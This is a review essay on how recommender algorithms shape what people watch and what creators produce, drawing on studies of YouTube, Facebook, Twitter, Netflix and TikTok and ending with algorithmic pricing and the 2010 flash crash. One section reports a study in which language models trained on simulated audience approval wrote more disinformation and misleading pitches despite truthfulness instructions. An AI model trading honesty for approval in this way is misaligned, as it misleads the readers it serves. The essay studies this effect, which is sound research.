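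The experiment does not fully support the first part of this conclusion. Some of the videos in the real person's history probably came from the sidebar or homepage. Suppose the sidebar offers 30 videos, three of them far-right, and a man who uses only the sidebar picks a far-right video half the time. A bot picking at random would do so 10 per cent of the time. The study would attribute the difference of 40 percentage points to his preferences, although he found every one of those videos through the recommender. Without it, he might have searched for similar videos or watched something else.

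The experiment is better evidence against the fear that YouTube leads passive viewers to increasingly extreme videos. When the bots ran in early 2023, viewers who let YouTube choose would on average have seen more moderate videos than the far-right viewers chose for themselves. The bots ran only on desktop computers and compressed months of viewing into two or three days, so YouTube's recommendations may differ for people who use phones or watch at a normal pace.

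The researchers also tested how quickly recommendations adapt when someone's viewing changes. Bots with far-right histories switched to watching what a randomly chosen centrist had watched. On average, far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 videos. A few remained on the homepage after 90, and the homepage adjusted more slowly for bots with longer far-right histories. This is some evidence against the self-sustaining view, because recommendations that depend on old clicks should be harder to escape. However, the researchers programmed the bots to switch, and a real person whose homepage still offers the old videos might go back to them.

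In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Liu and colleagues changed the recommendations that real people got, which none of these methods did. They built a video site that looked like YouTube, filled it with real YouTube videos and recommendations, and ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 people. Some participants got politically balanced recommendations and others got slanted ones. Even heavily slanted recommendations had only limited effects on people's opinions about policy. Exposure was short, so the result is weak evidence of what years of slanted recommendations would do.

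### Dividing responsibility between the feed and the user

In *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook* (2015), Facebook researchers Eytan Bakshy, Solomon Messing and Lada Adamic tried to measure the algorithm's share of the news people consume. They studied 10.1 million American users who stated their politics on their profiles, and compared the news their friends shared, the news that appeared in their feeds and the news they clicked on.

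The researchers estimated that ranking reduced the share of news from the other political side by about 5 per cent for conservatives and 8 per cent for liberals. Users' own choices then reduced it by 17 per cent for conservatives and 6 per cent for liberals. The researchers concluded that individual choices mattered more than ranking, although ranking had a slightly larger estimated effect for liberals.

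Critics objected that nobody can cleanly separate the effect of ranking from the effect of users' choices. Suppose a liberal ignores conservative articles one year and Facebook shows her fewer the next. The study would count the missing articles as an effect of ranking, although the ranking was responding to her choices. But she may have ignored the articles because Facebook had placed them where she rarely looked, in which case ranking had influenced her choices. The researchers adjusted for the position of articles when they measured clicks, but that doesn't account for how earlier feeds had shaped what people liked. Users who state their politics on their profiles may also differ from those who don't, and Facebook has changed its ranking many times since data collection ended in early 2015.

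Twitter had a better baseline because, when it introduced its ranked feed in 2016, it kept a random 1 per cent of users on the chronological one. *Algorithmic amplification of politics on Twitter* (Huszár et al., 2022) used this group to measure how much further politicians' tweets reached with ranking than without it. In six of the seven countries studied, the mainstream right gained more from ranking than the mainstream left.

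Because Twitter had assigned users at random, the ranking, not who chose to use it, caused this difference in reach. Like the later shift in opinions on X, the difference could still have been a by-product of promoting whatever drew the most engagement. The study also didn't measure whether people wanted the extra tweets. Its data are from 2020, and X has rebuilt its ranking since then.

### How much Netflix viewing depends on recommendations

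*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) estimates what would happen if Netflix's recommendations were worse, and its results can be compared with Netflix's 80 per cent. The study covers two million American subscribers and about 7,000 films and series over 35 days in early 2025. All the researchers either worked for Netflix or had been paid by it.

In their model, a subscriber each day picks the title with the highest value to them, or watches nothing:

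value of a title = match with the user's tastes + recommendation bonus + chance

The model infers a person's tastes from what they have watched before. The bonus depends on the title and on where it appears on the homepage. The bonus is hard to estimate because Netflix recommends titles to the people most likely to watch them anyway. But Netflix also shows some titles partly at random to learn about them, so similar users get somewhat different homepages, and the researchers relied on these differences.

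The researchers tested the model in an experiment with eight groups of about a million people each, making some kinds of title more prominent and others less so. The model's predictions of what people would watch instead correlated at 0.86 with what they did watch. The researchers then used the model to estimate what would happen if Netflix replaced its recommender with a simpler one. Engagement here means the chance that someone watches anything on a given day. Concentration is the sum of the squared viewing shares of all titles, which rises when a few titles take most of the audience.

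| Replacement for Netflix's recommender | Change in engagement | Change in concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Titles chosen at random | −16% | −2.5% |
| The most popular titles, the same for everyone | −12% | +42.5% |
| An older method of personalisation, standard around 2015 | −4% | +37.5% |

About 80 per cent of viewing starts from a recommendation, but random recommendations would reduce engagement by 16 per cent, because some people would search for what they wanted, carry on with a series or find something acceptable among the random titles. Zielnicki and colleagues think their figures are probably too low, because people now trust the homepage to suit them and would trust a random one less. Someone who got random titles for a year might stop looking at the homepage or cancel their subscription.

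The figures for the most popular titles are harder to reconcile with the view that recommenders reflect what people want. Engagement would fall by only 12 per cent, but viewing would become much more concentrated on a few titles. On these estimates, the recommender affects what people with the same tastes watch more than how often they watch.

The researchers also compared how often people watched a given title when Netflix recommended it to them with how often the average user would watch it without a recommendation. About 51 per cent of the difference arose because Netflix had picked people who were already more likely to watch. Another 7 per cent was the effect a recommendation would have on the average user, and the remaining 42 per cent arose because recommendations had a larger effect on the people Netflix picked.

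The recommendation therefore caused about half the difference, but the split between the last two parts depends heavily on the model. A given title gets the same bonus for every user, and in this type of model the bonus adds more viewing among people who already like the title. For example, a bonus that triples the chance of watching adds 2 in 1,000 to a 1 in 1,000 chance, but 20 in 1,000 to a 10 in 1,000 chance. Some of the apparent success in choosing whom to show a title to therefore follows from the formula. Zielnicki and colleagues acknowledge that the model leaves out any other reason some users might respond more to recommendations than others.

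Aridor and colleagues report a real experiment, though it tested a much smaller change. For 60 days from February 2025, Netflix left its recommender unchanged for some of 8.56 million subscribers and gave the others every improvement its engineers made. The improvements raised viewing time by 0.37 per cent and the number of days on which people watched something by 0.21 per cent.

They also made recommendations 5.7 per cent less concentrated on the biggest hits, on the same measure, but viewing became only 1.2 per cent less concentrated. Moderately popular titles gained most, although nobody at Netflix had set out to promote them. The engineers were trying to increase engagement with the recommendations, and the change in which titles people watched was a side effect.

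People finished more titles and gave more thumbs-up ratings in total, which suggests they found more things they liked. The share of titles that got a thumbs-up fell slightly, perhaps because the better recommender also led people to start less suitable shows that they would otherwise have skipped.

### How much of a TikTok feed follows from past behaviour

TikTok's recommender chooses nearly everything in the main feed, so the share of viewing that starts from a recommendation is uninformative. A more useful measure is how much of the feed is based on the user's past activity.

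Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, studied TikTok's recommendations using records of 9.2 million video views from 347 people, who had requested their data under European law and donated it to researchers. The researchers labelled a video "exploit" if they could link it to the user's earlier behaviour, for example because it shared a hashtag with a video the user had recently liked. They labelled every other video "explore", on the assumption that TikTok was testing whether the user might like something new.

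Between 30 and 50 per cent of the first thousand videos that people saw on TikTok were linked to their earlier behaviour. Likes and follows had the most influence. By contrast, a Wall Street Journal investigation using more than 100 automated accounts found that the time spent on a video was by itself a strong signal.

Labels based on shared hashtags are rough. Two videos can share a popular hashtag by chance, which would make the feed look more personal than it is. The feed would look less personal than it is if, for example, a video about sourdough followed from an interest in baking but shared no hashtag with earlier videos. The researchers compared the real feeds with those of five bots and with a randomised baseline to judge how much overlap to expect without personalisation.

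*Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier audits and found them hard to reproduce, with findings that didn't stay valid for long. In its own tests, accounts that liked videos at random got a wider range of topics at first, and their feeds narrowed only after about 1,000 videos. If real feeds develop the same way, the 30 to 50 per cent share applies to new users, and the share for experienced users could be higher.

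Even if a user's past behaviour fully determined their TikTok feed, any of the three views could still fit, because that behaviour may have been a response to what TikTok had shown them.

### Performative power

All these studies measure the effect of one particular recommender or one particular change. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a more general measure of how far a platform could change people's behaviour if it wanted to. They define performative power as

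*P* = sup over *f* of (1/*N*) × Σ E[dist(*z*(*u*), *z*_*f*(*u*))]

Here *N* is the number of people, and *z*(*u*) is what person *u* does now, such as the minutes she spends on political videos. The term *z*_*f*(*u*) is what she would do if the platform made the change *f* to its algorithm. The formula averages the expected distance between the two over everyone, then takes the largest average that any such change could produce ("sup" is the least upper bound, in effect the maximum).

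Suppose three people watch 30, 10 and 20 minutes of political video a day, and after some change to the recommender they would watch 40, 10 and 10. The average stays at 20 minutes, so an experiment that compared averages would find no effect. But the individual viewing times change by 10, 0 and 10 minutes, an average of about 6.7, so performative power is at least that large. A recommender that pushed people in opposite directions could have a lot of power that such experiments miss.

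A company with no performative power can only learn to predict people as they are, much as a small farmer has to accept the market price of wheat. A company with a lot of this power can also profit by changing them, as Russell feared. Hardt and colleagues proved that performative power limits the extra accuracy a company can gain from such steering. In their simple model of a market, a monopoly has the most power, the ability to personalise increases it, and two companies with interchangeable services have none.

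Researchers cannot test every possible change or observe the same person both with and without one. But they can measure the average effect of a single change, and performative power must be at least that large.

*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured how much a search engine's ranking affects what people click. More than 80 people installed a browser extension that sometimes rearranged their search results at random. It recorded about 57,000 searches over five months. When the extension moved Google's top result down one place, that result got 42 per cent fewer clicks. Moving it down two places reduced its clicks by more than 50 per cent. When the extension also added advertisements or shopping boxes, on searches where Google normally shows them, the reduction reached 66 per cent.

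If people clicked only according to fixed preferences, the order wouldn't have mattered, so its effect is among the clearest evidence against a strict version of the reflection view. But people may still have got what they wanted. Someone looking for a museum's opening hours may be equally happy with any of the first three results and click on whichever comes first.

The researchers had an antitrust case in mind. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own price-comparison service in search results and moving rival services down, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, work through an example of what the click figures could mean for such a rival. Suppose 80 per cent of its visitors come from Google, and 70 per cent of those come when it is among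 the top two results. They assume that the effect for the second result is a fifth smaller than for the first and, to be cautious, use the smaller effect for both. Google could then redirect

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66 ≈ 30 per cent

of the rival's traffic. A calculation like this depends on one person's clicks not affecting another's, which is a reasonable assumption for a search but much less so for a social feed. Google has also added AI-generated summaries above many of its results, so the original percentages may no longer hold.

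### Tastes that formed before the study began

The evidence best supports the reflection view for the broad kinds of things people consume and how much they consume. After 2019, people who watched extremist channels on YouTube had mostly sought them out, and recommendations tended to be milder than what they chose. Without personalisation, Netflix would lose much less viewing than the 80 per cent it attributes to recommendations suggests. The evidence supports the reflection view less well when people choose between similar items. The order of search results changes which link people click on, and a different Netflix recommender would change which shows become hits.

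But all these studies start with the tastes people already had when the data began. Suppose a man joined YouTube in 2014 to watch videos about old aircraft. Recommendations led him to war documentaries and then to political commentary, and by 2018 he had subscribed to several far-right channels. In a 2020 survey, he would count as a resentful viewer who had chosen to subscribe. In 2022, YouTube would recommend milder videos to a bot copying his viewing than the ones he chose himself. Both findings would be accurate, but neither would show that the recommender had helped form his tastes.

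The Netflix model has the same limitation, because it infers people's tastes from what they watched while Netflix was making recommendations to them. If years of recommendations have given someone a liking for crime dramas, the model treats that liking as independent of the recommender. When it simulates a random homepage, she still looks for crime dramas, so its estimate of the recommender's influence leaves out the effect on her taste.

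Twitter's holdout group came closest to solving this problem. Some of its members had gone without a ranked feed for four years by the time of the study, while comparable users had used one every day. Comparing what the two groups liked, or whom they followed, could have shown whether ranking had changed their tastes. Huszár and colleagues instead used the groups to measure the reach of politicians' tweets.

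## How ranking changes what people produce

Even Twitter's holdout group didn't escape ranking completely, because the people whose tweets they read had audiences that mostly used the ranked feed. If ranking had led some of these people to write angrier tweets, the holdout group would have read them too, and comparing the two groups would not have revealed the change.

Ranking gives some posts more readers than others. People who post notice what does well and make more of it, which changes the set of posts users choose from. This is a second feedback loop, alongside the one that trains the recommender on users' clicks.

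A recommender can predict every user's preferences accurately while the posts available to some of them get worse. Suppose a woman would enjoy a photograph of a harbour at 8 out of 10, a complaint about cyclists at 5 and a recipe at 4. At first the recommender shows her the photograph first. But most other users reply to complaints, so the photographers get few viewers and eventually stop posting. The recommender then puts the complaint first, since it is the best post still available to her. Its predictions are as accurate as before, but her enjoyment has dropped from 8 to 5. The log records only that she chose a complaint over a recipe. Switching to a chronological feed wouldn't help her, because it would have no photographs either.

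### Ranking as a selection environment

Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, calls engagement ranking a selection environment. Ranking rewards some messages, people learn from this which kinds spread, and the information available to everyone gradually changes. He argues that this explains how ranked feeds can have mixed short-term effects on people's opinions and still pose serious risks to shared information.

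An invented example shows how both could be true. A platform carries 1,000 posts a day, 200 of them hostile. Ranking doesn't change readers' opinions, but it encourages hostile writers to post more, so their output grows by 3 per cent a month while everyone else's stays the same. After two years there are about 407 hostile posts a day, and their share has risen from a fifth to a third. In a seven-week experiment, the number would rise only from 200 to about 210, and the treatment and control groups would see the same increase.

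Clementson's commentary starts from the experiments on Facebook, Instagram and X. Those experiments measured readers, so their results are equally compatible with a large effect on what people write and with no effect. Showing that ranking changes what people write requires evidence about writers.

### Outrage that earns likes

Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues looked for such evidence on Twitter in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021). They trained a classifier on 26,000 labelled tweets to recognise moral outrage, which they defined as a reaction to a perceived moral wrong that involves emotions such as anger or disgust and a wish to blame or punish someone. They applied it to the tweet histories of 7,331 users, a total of 12.7 million tweets. Half of these users had tweeted about the 2018 Senate hearings on Brett Kavanaugh's nomination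 to the Supreme Court. The other half, who were less politically engaged, had tweeted about United Airlines forcibly removing a passenger from a plane.

Twitter users expressed more outrage the day after their outrage earned more likes and shares. If that feedback doubled, say from 5 likes and shares to 10, they expressed 2 to 3 per cent more outrage. The analysis controlled for how much each person tweeted, their number of followers, the outrage they had expressed in the previous week and the feedback on their other tweets.

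Brady and colleagues acknowledge that the effect is small but argue that it can add up over time and across a network. Adding up over time would be hard if each 2.5 per cent rise takes twice as much feedback, because thirty such rises in a row would require feedback to grow from 5 likes to more than 5 billion. But the effect was smaller among people who had been tweeting for longer, perhaps because they had done most of their learning before the study began. If so, the estimate misses much of that learning.

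People also expressed more outrage if the accounts in their networks were more politically extreme, whatever their own politics. They may have learned to do so from those accounts, or people who were already prone to outrage may have chosen to follow them. The Twitter data can't distinguish between these explanations or establish that likes caused the later outrage.

The researchers therefore ran two experiments on a simulated Twitter, each with 120 participants. Participants scrolled through 12 tweets from their "new" network. For one group, nine of the tweets expressed outrage, and for the other, none did. Participants then chose between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one over 30 rounds, with an incentive to collect as many likes as they could.

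In the first experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes on average than neutral ones. In the opening round, people who had seen the outraged feed favoured an outraged tweet by odds of about 5 to 1, while the others favoured a neutral one by about 1.7 to 1. Both groups then chose outrage more often as the rounds went on. In the second experiment, the group that had seen a neutral feed earned more likes for neutral tweets and learned to post them. A platform that gave neutral posts a bigger audience might therefore get more of them.

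The experiments show that people can learn what a network rewards. But the participants were playing for likes and picking from ready-made tweets, so the results don't show how far people would go in changing what they say about things they care about.

The Twitter study did not isolate the effect of ranking either, because the likes came from readers, who would give them on a chronological feed too. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* cites earlier work by Brady and colleagues, which found that each additional word with both moral and emotional content raised a tweet's expected retweets by about 20 per cent. Ranking by engagement would increase such an advantage by showing the tweet to more people. A platform that changed its ranking on a known date makes it easier to see how ranking itself affects producers.

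### Facebook's change of 2018

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its News Feed would favour "meaningful interactions" between people. In *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018), Adam Mosseri, then head of the News Feed, wrote that posts from friends and family would rank higher, as would posts that inspire "back-and-forth discussion in the comments". He said that publishers and businesses would lose reach, and that Facebook would keep demoting posts that goad people into commenting.

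Facebook had another motive, which it publicised less. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reported from internal documents that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and that staff feared people might eventually stop using Facebook.

Staff had little more than a month to decide how much each kind of interaction was worth. According to Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* (2021), they settled on 1 point for a like, 5 for a reaction emoji or a reshare without added text, and 30 for a "significant" comment, meaning one with about five or more different words. They multiplied the points by 0.5 if the two people's only connection was a shared group, and by 0.3 if they were strangers. A five-word insult from a stranger therefore earned 9 points (30 × 0.3).

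Facebook based these numbers on a survey of more than 69,000 people in five countries about which interactions they found meaningful, and on experiments measuring how much more people posted when they got extra feedback. So the company was already considering how ranking affects what people produce, but it was thinking of ordinary users sharing their news, not professionals. The documents contain no mention of Facebook asking people about the content of the posts or comments.

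Professionals adapted quickly. In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a Facebook official to complain that divisive material was going viral and creating an incentive to make more. His example was a BuzzFeed list of things that nearly all white people supposedly say, which drew 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Videos about news and articles about animals had trouble reaching people. He wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

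Political parties told Facebook much the same. According to an internal report from April 2019, a Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had shifted its posts from 50 per cent negative to 80 per cent. Parties in Spain had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, but claimed they tried to avoid them. Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints in Taiwan and India.

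This is unusually direct evidence of the second loop, because the people who changed their posts named the ranking as their reason. But they also had something to gain from blaming it. BuzzFeed's traffic fell by 13 per cent in the first half of 2018, and a political party would probably rather blame an algorithm for its attacks than its own strategists. The 80 per cent figure is one team's estimate of its own output. Hagey and Horwitz add that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43 per cent in 15 months, but that period began before the ranking changed, during the clashes over Catalan independence in the autumn of 2017. A 2019 report described by Nieman Lab (2021) found that the change had pushed up articles on abortion, religion and guns, but this finding is about what people saw rather than what publishers produced.

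Facebook's staff proposed remedies. In spring 2020 the company began giving civic and health posts less credit for the comments and shares they were likely to get further down a chain of reshares. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, was open to testing a broader version but wouldn't launch it if it reduced engagement much. That September, staff announced that the angry reaction, which Facebook had already cut from 5 points to 1.5, would be worth nothing. In August 2021 the company expanded tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares when ranking political posts. Facebook has changed its ranking many times since, so these weights no longer apply.

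Hardly anyone seems to have wanted the result. The company had announced the opposite aim, the parties complained, and in the summer of 2018 many users said in Facebook's surveys that their feeds had got worse. The steering view explains the direction of the change better than the self-sustaining view, even if nobody chose it and the lack of support seems to fit the self-sustaining view. Publishers and parties made more of what the formula rewarded, and when managers had the chance to change the formula more widely, they put engagement first.

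### When creators specialise and when they converge

Economists and computer scientists have tried to predict what a given ranking would lead people to make. In *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms*, Hron and Krauth (2022) model creators as players in an "exposure game", in which each chooses what to make so that the algorithm will show it as often as possible. They look for a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no creator could gain exposure by changing their content while everyone else's stayed the same.

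Suppose a platform has 100 viewers, 60 of them cookery fans and 40 football fans, and three creators. Each viewer watches one video, and each creator can make one video about either subject. If all three make cookery videos, they get 33.3 views each. Whether one of them should switch to football depends on how strictly the recommender matches videos to fans.

| How much likelier a fan is to be shown a given matching video than a given non-matching one | Views for a creator who switches to football | Result |
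|---|---|---|
| Twice as likely | 32.0 | Nobody switches, and all three make cookery videos |
| Ten times as likely | 36.2 | One creator switches to football |
| Fans see only matching videos | 40.0 | One creator switches to football |

In the top row, the recommender often shows people videos outside their known interests, a practice called exploration. The football video then reaches too few football fans to make up for the cookery fans its maker has lost. Jiang and colleagues recommended exploration because it stops a user's interests from narrowing too fast. In this example, it also removes the incentive to make videos for the football minority, who get only cookery videos as a result.

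An example with three creators and two subjects is too small to predict what would happen on a real platform, where exploration may also help an unusual creator find an audience. Hron and Krauth ran models using data on film ratings and music listening, and found that the diversity of what creators would make depended strongly on how much the algorithm explored. They suggest that companies use such models to audit a new algorithm before releasing it.

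*Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (2022) models producers who earn a fixed amount for each user they win and pay more to make better content. Whether they specialise depends on how much users differ and how much it costs to please different users at once. Suppose a programme good enough for cookery fans costs 1, and so does one for football fans. If a programme that satisfies both groups just as well costs 1.4, that is cheaper than making two, and producers tend to all make the combined programme. If it costs 4, they tend to specialise. The paper also shows that specialisation can leave producers with a profit, because they face less competition.

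In both examples, users' tastes never change and the recommender always predicts them correctly, yet the available content depends on a setting in the algorithm or on the cost of production. The available content is therefore a poor guide to what people want, even on a platform that serves them well.

A platform may also deliberately show people things they don't want. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (Chen, Li and Preuss, 2026) models a platform that earns its money from advertising and whose creators work for exposure. Even when the platform has complete information, its best algorithm recommends some content that viewers would be better off not watching, because the exposure keeps the creators producing.

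If a beginner's video lowers the enjoyment of each of 100 viewers by 0.1 units, they lose 10 in total. But if having an audience encourages her to make later videos worth 30 to them, they gain 20 overall, even though all 100 would have said in a survey on the first day that they didn't want the recommendation. A feed that differs from what users say they want can therefore be an investment in future content. X's boost for little-known authors may have this purpose. The paper doesn't conclude that the platform invests as its viewers would wish, because the platform can turn only part of their enjoyment into advertising revenue, which distorts what people make and watch.

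### Language models trained to please an audience

People take time to learn what a network rewards, and many of them have scruples, but an engineer can train a language model directly on an audience's reactions. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) did this with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote competing social media posts about each of 1,024 news articles, and 20 readers simulated by GPT-4o-mini picked the post they preferred. El and Zou then trained each model to imitate the winning posts. In a variation called text feedback, they also trained the model to predict what the readers thought of the posts.

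Afterwards the models wrote posts about 1,024 new articles, and GPT-4o checked the posts for disinformation. One post had raised the reported death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. El and Zou found that engagement rose by 7.5 per cent, while the share of posts with disinformation rose from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent, an increase of 188.6 per cent, although the models had been instructed to stay truthful.

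That was the most dramatic of eight results. El and Zou used both training methods on both models, then repeated the experiments with a second set of simulated readers, described by age, income and similar traits instead of a short biography.

| Model and training | Wins against the untrained model, first audience | Change in disinformation | Wins, second audience | Change in disinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
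| Qwen, winning posts only | 55.4% | +139% | 52.4% | −12% |
| Qwen, with text feedback | 57.5% | +189% | 55.7% | +77% |
| Llama, winning posts only | 52.8% | −15% | 55.1% | −25% |
| Llama, with text feedback | 52.4% | −29% | 55.8% | −3% |

The trained models won more often in all eight cases, but disinformation rose in three and fell in five. For social media posts, the experiment therefore shows that competition for approval can make a model less truthful, but not that it usually does. The results were more consistent in two other tasks El and Zou set. Populist language in campaign statements and misleading claims in sales pitches increased for both models with both audiences.

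The disinformation counts are also uncertain. People checked 20 of GPT-4o's verdicts on the social media posts and found disinformation in one of the ten posts it had passed. Ten is a tiny sample, but if the true rate were near one in ten, GPT-4o would have missed more disinformation than it caught. El and Zou tested the models on human readers only for sales pitches, where people preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons. They point out that real users, unlike simulated ones, can draw on outside knowledge and penalize fabrications.

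A person may also filter what a model writes before it reaches the feed. In The Wayfinder's *The Algorithm Is Your Asshole Boyfriend* (2026), a writer on disinformation lists what she has done to suit the ranking on various platforms. She learned to edit video, set montages to trending audio and gave up evenings with her family to make reaction clips. She also asked AI tools to write opening lines, and found the lines "almost uniformly inaccurate and incendiary". She didn't use clickbait, and one video she had spent hours on got 788 views. Her account fits the idea that ranking changes the form of people's work more readily than its honesty. It also fits Clementson's idea of selection, since someone with fewer scruples might have got more views.

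It is harder to say how much of the AI-made material in live feeds is due to ranking. AI makes posts easy to produce, which would increase the supply on a chronological feed too, where posting more often is enough to get seen more. To attribute this material to ranking, researchers would have to show that it makes up a larger share of what people see, or grows faster, where the algorithm rewards it.

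### Whether supply follows demand

The political scientists Kevin Munger and Joseph Phillips proposed a different explanation for the growth of right-wing politics on YouTube, based on supply and demand. They argued that an audience for such videos already existed, that YouTube made it cheap to produce videos for that audience, and that the algorithm played a smaller part. Munger has written that in his model the audience's feedback to producers is "by far the largest effect", and that companies like people to believe algorithms are powerful because they use that supposed power to sell advertising. The University of Pennsylvania's *What public discourse gets wrong about misinformation online* also challenges the popular story that algorithms push harmful content onto people who wouldn't otherwise look for it.

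Facebook's documents offer this account some support. A memo of November 2018 reported that BuzzFeed links with more negative comments also got more clicks, and that the problem extended well beyond BuzzFeed. Nobody made people click. Yet Munger's emphasis on feedback doesn't exclude an effect of ranking, because the feedback a producer receives depends on both:

likes = number of people who see the post × share of them who like it

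Suppose 10,000 people see a writer's angry post and 2 per cent like it, while 2,000 see her calm post and 5 per cent like it. She sees 200 likes against 100 and concludes that her readers prefer anger, although those who saw the calm post were more than twice as likely to like it. Whether demand or ranking better explains what she writes next depends on whether the percentages or the audience sizes influence it more.

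Platforms record both numbers, but comparing them isn't enough, because the recommender also chooses who sees each post. The 5 per cent might have been 1 per cent if the calm post had gone to the same people as the angry one. A platform could test whether exposure changes what people write by picking some calm posts at random, showing them to more people of the same kind as before, and tracking what their authors wrote over the following months. If those authors wrote more calm posts than authors whose calm posts weren't picked, exposure would have changed the supply without any change in taste.

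Outsiders could run a more modest test by comparing the Polish parties' posts on Facebook and Twitter. If voters had simply come to want more attacks in 2018, the parties should have become more negative on both sites. If Facebook's new weights were responsible, the change should have begun on Facebook after January and been smaller elsewhere. The difference would be harder to see if parties copied the same posts to both sites, and the test would work only if Twitter's ranking stayed much the same that year.

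## Cases in which algorithms respond mainly to each other

People click, reply or write posts at every step of a social feed, so a strange result could come from them or from the software. Some other systems run for minutes or months with hardly any human decisions between steps. Studying them can show whether interacting programs are able to reach outcomes that none of their owners wanted. That wouldn't by itself show that recommenders do so, because a recommender depends on people continuing to respond, and some of these systems don't.

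### Two sellers and a textbook

In April 2011 a member of Michael Eisen's biology laboratory at Berkeley went to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook, on Amazon. Used copies started at $35.54, but new copies, offered by two sellers, started at $1,730,045.91. In *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen describes how he kept reloading the page until he worked out the rules behind the prices.

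Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price just below that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price well above profnath's:

profnath's new price = 0.9983 × bordeebook's price

bordeebook's new price = 1.270589 × profnath's price

One round of both rules multiplies bordeebook's price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268. Because this is more than 1, the prices rise by about 27 per cent a day without limit. The table applies the two rules, starting from a price Eisen saw bordeebook ask.

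| Round | profnath | bordeebook |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | $3.54 million |
| 1 | $3.53 million | $4.49 million |
| 2 | $4.48 million | $5.69 million |
| 3 | $5.68 million | $7.22 million |
| 4 | $7.21 million | $9.16 million |
| 8 | $18.65 million | $23.70 million |

The price in the eighth round matches the highest Eisen recorded, $23,698,655.93. At the same rate, the price would have taken about 51 days to rise that high from $135, so it may have been climbing for weeks before anyone in his laboratory noticed.

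Each rule probably made sense to the seller who chose it. Eisen guesses that profnath had a copy and wanted to undercut other sellers slightly. He thinks bordeebook had no copy and planned to buy profnath's if someone ordered it, so it needed a markup. Any markup above about 0.17 per cent would have made the prices keep rising, since 1/0.9983 is about 1.0017.

On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because someone had noticed the earlier price. Bordeebook's price soon dropped to $134.97, which is 1.270589 times profnath's, so Bordeebook's pricing rule was evidently still running.

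The programs followed a course that neither owner intended and no customer wanted. After the start, the two multipliers alone determined what happened. The spiral could continue only because neither rule took sales into account. A recommender that promoted something equally unwanted would at least receive data showing that people scrolled past it.

### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010 the main American share indexes, which had already lost more than 4 per cent, fell another 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Staff at two regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, reconstructed the event in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Their account focuses on the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index and was then worth about $50,000.

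The sale that began the crash was a human decision. A mutual fund company sold 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against falling share prices. *Flash Crash report released* (2010) quotes a New York Times article that identifies the company as Waddell & Reed. The company used a program supplied by Barclays Capital but chose the settings itself. The program was set to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, and it sold the 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes. In an earlier sale of similar size, the company had combined manual trading with programs that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell.

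Many of the early buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell rapidly and seldom hold much for long. When they had more contracts than they wanted, they sold too, often to each other. This raised the trading volume, which made the fund's program sell faster. Suppose 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, so the program's target for the next minute is to sell 900. If the fast traders then pass the same contracts around until volume reaches 30,000 a minute, the target rises to 2,700, although no new buyer has arrived.

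| Time (Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The fund's program starts selling |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | Fast traders sell about 2,000 of the 3,300 contracts they have built up, and the price falls about 3 per cent |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | Fast traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings, and the price falls another 1.7 per cent |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's software pauses trading for five seconds |
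| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and prices steady and then recover |
| About 2:51 | The fund's program stops selling |

By 2:45 the program had sold only about 35,000 contracts, so it sold more than half of the total after the pause, while prices were mostly rising. The size of the order can't explain the crash by itself. The crash also depended on how many others were willing to buy, and buy orders for the E-mini had shrunk by more than half since the morning because of worries about European debt.

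The crisis then spread to individual shares. Many trading firms' systems had stopped automatically after the sudden fall, and people had to decide whether to restart them. Some withdrew from the market, fearing a catastrophe they hadn't yet heard about. With few real offers left, some shares traded at placeholder prices as low as a penny or as high as $100,000. After the market closed, the exchanges and a regulator cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent above or below earlier levels.

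### Disputes about the cause

*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examined every E-mini trade on that day and the three days before. It found that the fast traders' pattern of buying and selling didn't change significantly while prices fell. The 2014 version concluded that these traders had not caused the crash but had contributed to it by trading ahead of slower participants. The study isn't independent support for the official report, which drew partly on an early version of it.

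*The Flash Crash* (Menkveld and Yueshen, 2019) proposes that the links between trading venues may have failed. Traders normally buy a share where it is cheap and sell it where it is expensive, which lets a seller on one venue reach buyers on others. Menkveld and Yueshen's summary for INSEAD Knowledge reports that prices had diverged across venues just before the crash, and that the shares affected first were also the first to crash. They describe the evidence as suggestive.

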